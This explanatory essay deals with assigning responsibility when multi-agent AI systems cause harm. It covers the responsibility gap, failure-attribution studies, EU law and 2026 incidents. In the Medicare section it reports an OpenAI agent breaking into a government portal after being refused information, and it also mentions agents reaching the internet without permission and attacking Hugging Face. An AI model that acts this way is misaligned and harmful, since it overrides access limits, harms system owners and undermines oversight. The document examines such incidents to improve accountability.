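The insurer has less reason to worry about rivals, because a forced fraud check costs it only 500 euros a day. It can commit to an automatic halt where speed matters. When a payment goes to a stranger's account, for example, the software halts transfers for an hour, and no employee can override it. A manager then decides whether to extend the halt, replace it with a milder restriction or lift it, unless the law requires the insurer to suspend use. If the manager does nothing, the halt continues. Anyone who lifts it has to record the reason and the result of the restart test.

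## Who is responsible when no single agent caused the harm

A stop condition determines who must act after an alarm. When harm still happens, the question "Who is responsible?" can mean what caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who must pay.

Suppose the invented insurer refuses an honest claim for a leaking roof. The claimant can't afford the repair, and by the time the insurer corrects its mistake, rain has ruined the ceiling below. The intake agent had kept its record short, as instructed, and left out the claimant's explanation of why the roofer's invoice had two dates. The fraud-check agent treated the unexplained dates as suspicious. A shared note from an earlier dispute advised caution with that roofer. A human reviewer, with 60 claims to examine that day and eight minutes for each, approved the refusal.

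All of this helped to cause the harm. How the insurer divided the work determines whose job it was to prevent wrong refusals, and it may have been nobody's. A manager who knew that eight minutes was too short could deserve the most blame. Payment for the roof is the easiest question to settle, because the policy obliges the insurer to pay valid claims whichever agent went wrong. Whether it also owes the claimant a new ceiling may depend on fault and on national law.

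### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for a harm. His argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so in some cases neither its maker nor its operator has this knowledge and control.
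3. The machine cannot be responsible itself.

If all three are true, society must either accept that no one is responsible for some harms or stop using such machines. Matthias was writing about the learning programs of his time, but his argument seems even stronger for interacting agents. An engineer who understood each of the insurer's agents could still fail to predict a strategy they develop together.

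One reply is that people rarely need to foresee a harm in detail to be responsible for it. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian, even though he couldn't have known which one he would hit, because he knew that driving drunk was dangerous. Likewise, the insurer can't know which honest claimant its agents will refuse, but it can know that agents with memories drift and that someone should check them. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm disputes the claim that people lose control of these systems. He argues that a machine acts as part of a collaboration that humans lead, because people set its goals, supervise it and can change or stop it.

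*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for what a military robot does. This ensures that someone has to answer for the outcome. It is less clear that accepting a role is enough to make a person blameworthy for something they could not have prevented. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that there is a gap, because we can hold people responsible in ways other than blaming them, such as demanding an explanation or insisting that they change how they work.

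These replies work well for drift that a deployer could have measured, but less well for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias may be right that no one deserves blame for that kind of harm. Someone can still have the task of preventing a repeat, and the law can require someone to pay compensation.

### Many hands and the nearest human

People can also escape blame when each of them controlled their own part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. At the insurer, an engineer limited the length of records, a manager set the reviewers' workload, and another employee allowed agents to share notes. Each could defend their own choice, and none of them chose to refuse an honest claim.

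In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

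The insurer's reviewer is in this position. The log shows the reviewer's name beside the refusal, but the record didn't include the explanation of the two dates, and the reviewer had only eight minutes to look for it. Adding a human approval step can therefore make responsibility seem clearer while giving the human no real chance to prevent the harm.

### Experiments on finding the agent and the step

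Several research groups have tested whether software can use logs to find the cause of a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer research questions. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they treat the earliest as the cause.

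Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Language models given the same task named the correct agent 53.5% of the time at best, when they were shown the whole log at once. They did best at naming the correct step when they went through the log step by step, but were right only 14.2% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

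Missing information explains part of this. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what each agent received and wrote, along with the system's configuration. They also let software rerun a failed task from a suspected step to check whether changing that step would have helped. The 220 failures they studied came from three systems, one of which had only a single agent.

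| Share of failures attributed correctly | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The two studies used different failures and models, so only comparisons within each study are reliable. Even with the full record, the software named the wrong agent in about a third of cases, which is too often to rely on it for deciding who should pay for one claimant's ceiling. It may still be good enough for choosing what to repair, because Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

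The correct attribution of a failure is uncertain because experts disagree about which steps contributed to it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to work separately on 289 logs and mark every step that contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, two experts disagreed because they had different ideas of the right method. One expected the agents to search the web first, while the other accepted writing code first.

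In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several plausible causes. Their figures may exaggerate this, because experts who disagree about minor errors could still agree on the main one. When Chen and colleagues asked experts to name one responsible component and one step, the experts' first labels agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

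Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied single agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action after which the task could no longer succeed, and only 66 runs contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. By convention, researchers place such a failure at the step where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step scored between 67% and 96% without reading any of the run. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a cause.

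### When a complete log is not enough

When an agent fails by leaving something undone, a log can show who was at fault only if someone had already assigned the task. Chen and colleagues make this assignment in their definition. If one agent makes an error that a later checker is supposed to catch, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. By that rule, the insurer's refused claim is the reviewer's failure. The rule is reasonable if the checker has the time and information to check, but otherwise it creates the crumple zone that Elish describes.

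Joint causes are a separate difficulty, because whether one cause was decisive can depend on the others. Suppose the insurer refuses a claim when the claim's suspicion score reaches 10. The short record, the note about the roofer and a late reply from the claimant each add 4 points, for a total of 12. Removing any one of them would lower the score to 8 and the insurer would pay, so each was decisive. Now suppose an unusual bank account adds another 4. The total is 16, and removing any one item still leaves 12. None of the four is now decisive, even though the first three have not changed.

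The log in this example is complete and everyone agrees on the facts. More detail would not help, because each item was a reasonable ground for mild suspicion and the harm came from adding them together. If contributors were held responsible only for decisive errors, nobody would be responsible for this refusal or have a reason to change the scoring.

Assigning roles beforehand can fill this gap. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility to the agents and principals whose actions produced an outcome, and note that some outcomes have no single point of failure. They recommend that an identifiable party answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Someone also has to answer for results that arise across several agents and processes. The insurer could make one manager answerable for wrong refusals and let that manager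 measure them by planting honest claims, change the scoring, and reduce the reviewers' workload.

After the roof claim, the insurer could check the records to see whether the manager had measured wrong refusals and acted on the results, even if no single step had decided the outcome. If 1% of the insurer's 980 honest claims a day were refused, about ten people a day would be affected, enough for a manager to notice within a week. A manager without the power to change anything would only be another person blamed for harm they could not prevent.

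The Australian Government's standard for agencies suggests allocating monitoring duties across the system so that they do not overlap. This saves work and stops two teams from each relying on the other. But a list of duties organised by agent can still miss a harm that arises between agents, so the insurer should also list the possible harms and name someone responsible for each.

### Who can act in each setting

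A useful division of roles gives each task to someone who is able to do it, and that changes with the three governance settings.

| Role | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests the model, announces new versions and corrects faults | Also warns every participant that uses the same faulty model | Also investigates harm that outsiders report |
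| Deployer | Answers for the whole system, including what its agents do together | Answers for its own agents and shares logs as agreed | Answers for its own agents and limits what they accept from strangers |
| Platform | Often the deployer itself | Sets the rules, tests agents together and suspends participants | Can close accounts on its own service only |
| Human overseer | Can stop every agent | Can stop one company's agents and call the others | Can only withdraw the company's own agents |

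In the singular setting, an insurer has little excuse for claiming that nobody was responsible for how its agents interacted. Under federated governance, the platform is often the only party that sees every message, so it is best placed to monitor the group as a whole. However, because the participants bear most of the losses, the platform will probably monitor the group only if the agreement requires it.

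The gap in responsibility is largest in open environments. If a thousand companies' agents together overload a booking service, each company can show that its own agent made only a few requests, and none could have prevented the harm alone. Assigning responsibility for preventing such harm would require a public authority, or a standard that all the companies had to follow.

### What the EU AI Act requires

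The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the deployer, who uses a system, from the provider, who develops it or has it developed and supplies or uses it under its own name. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not car and home insurance claims. The invented claims system therefore probably falls outside these duties, but they would apply if the insurer used similar agents to price health insurance.

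| Article | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 14 | The design must let people understand, override and interrupt the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state |
| 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies the system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, takes on the provider's duties |
| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it may present a risk |
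| 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it |

Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so giving a reviewer only eight minutes per case would be evidence against the deployer. Under Article 73, the duty to report begins once a provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the provider can't wait until it has found the decisive step. It may send an incomplete report first, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.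 OpenAI had no such duty when it rebuilt its shared service in July 2026 and erased the agents' message board.

The six-month retention period for logs in Article 26 is a minimum and may be too short for harm that develops slowly. If fraud takes six months to surface, a deployer that keeps logs only as long as required will already be deleting the earliest ones when investigators start to need them.

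Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. An emergent strategy can hardly qualify, since nobody specified it. It could count as a substantial modification if it was unforeseen and affected the system's compliance with the Act. But Article 25 refers to a person who makes the modification, and with drift there may be no such person and no clear date. If a safety check weakens by one percentage point a month, the change in any single month may not look substantial.

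The Act works best when one provider is responsible for one system. An insurer that builds five agents for its own use under its own name is both provider and deployer, and can assess them together. If its intake agent deals with a claimant's AI assistant, each system may have met its own requirements, but nobody has to assess how the two work together. The stop function in Article 14 covers only the provider's own system. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and suppliers of its components, but this does not cover the claimant's assistant, which is not a component of the insurer's system.

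Article 72 comes closest to covering groups of agents. It requires the provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems, but it does not give the provider access to those systems' logs.

### Who pays, and who audits

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for damage from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

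Strict product liability largely avoids the responsibility gap, because compensation does not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist at release, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within its control. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost later. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

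The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a claimant recover an unpaid claim or the insurer recover money lost to fraud. The ruined ceiling is property damage, but a court would have to accept that the refused payment caused it. Someone must also show that a particular product was defective, and it may be unclear which one was if two companies' agents each met reasonable expectations and did harm only together.

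Illinois Senate Bill 315 concerns audits, which could help before harm occurs. An auditor can check whether a company has assigned its safety tasks and carries them out, even if no one knows what caused a particular failure. But an auditor who examines one company at a time will miss harm that arises only when that company's agents interact with another company's.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal refused it some of the information it wanted. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The case is useful for examining whether organisations had assigned the tasks of noticing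 and reporting an incident, but not for examining how to divide responsibility within a group of agents, because only one agent is known to have been involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
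| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, sees the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

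OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. During that time, the portal was online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about but the portal's owner did not. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but also said that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

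OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company "should have handled our responsibilities better" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. He also told the inquiry that staff had seen the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

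The four questions have different answers here. The agent's actions caused the breach, together with a flaw in an old portal and the absence of the safeguards that public models have. Services Australia had the task of securing the portal. OpenAI had the task of controlling its agent and, once it knew of the breach, was the only party able to warn Services Australia. The agency may deserve criticism for the flaw, but it can't have been at fault for staying silent about a breach it had not noticed. As for payment, the government was still considering in October whether the breach had violated Australian law.

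The responsibility gap explains little of this. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agent would attack this portal, although by June it knew that some of its agents had reached the internet without permission. The delay after 12 August resulted from a series of human decisions. Kwon blamed the novelty of the situation, which reasonably explains uncertainty about whom to call but is a weak explanation for waiting four weeks.

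A fixed reporting deadline would have helped more than a better way to assign blame. Under a 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Article 73 would probably not have applied even in the EU, because the model was unreleased, nobody had classified it as high-risk, and access to aggregate statistics may not count as a serious incident. Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting and that it now notifies those affected even when it does not fully understand an incident. He added that it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

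### Should outsiders investigate?

Reporting deadlines bring incidents to light without establishing their causes. METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents on 28 July 2026 (the date given on its *Updates* page), a month before its staff published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically, and outside researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigations would cover which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address the causes.

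A full investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Its own work on the Hugging Face attack fell well short of a full investigation, because it had only six days on site and could not run the research model.

There are good reasons to examine more than an agent's actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model meant harm, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. Each company involved may also see only part of an incident. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described an entry through stolen login details and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described one through a malicious dataset.

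The main objection to voluntary access is that it leaves the company in control. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after setting restrictive terms. A letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

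Even a regulator with legal powers would depend partly on the company's own search for incidents. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day and using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. No outside team is likely to match that. A regulator could, however, choose the questions, take random samples to check the results and punish a company for withholding records. Companies can also object that training data and details of unrepaired flaws are too sensitive to share, but this justifies restricting who sees them, not keeping investigators out.

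Searching for the agents' motives may also distract from the people in charge. Fortune reports that critics raised this concern about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents' message boards as "civilizations". METR's proposal makes the agents' motives a central question. Understanding those motives is useful for repairing a model, but it would not explain why staff let a test continue after an alert. The August investigation excluded OpenAI's response, so an investigation of responsibility would need a wider scope.

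The phrase "root cause" can suggest that there is only one. Since even experts disagree about which steps caused an ordinary failure, investigators should be free to report several contributing causes. Air-accident investigators already do this, and international rules make prevention their sole purpose, leaving blame and liability to others. That limit encourages witnesses to speak openly. However, an investigation of this kind would not settle who must pay, and injured people would still need their own legal right to the evidence.
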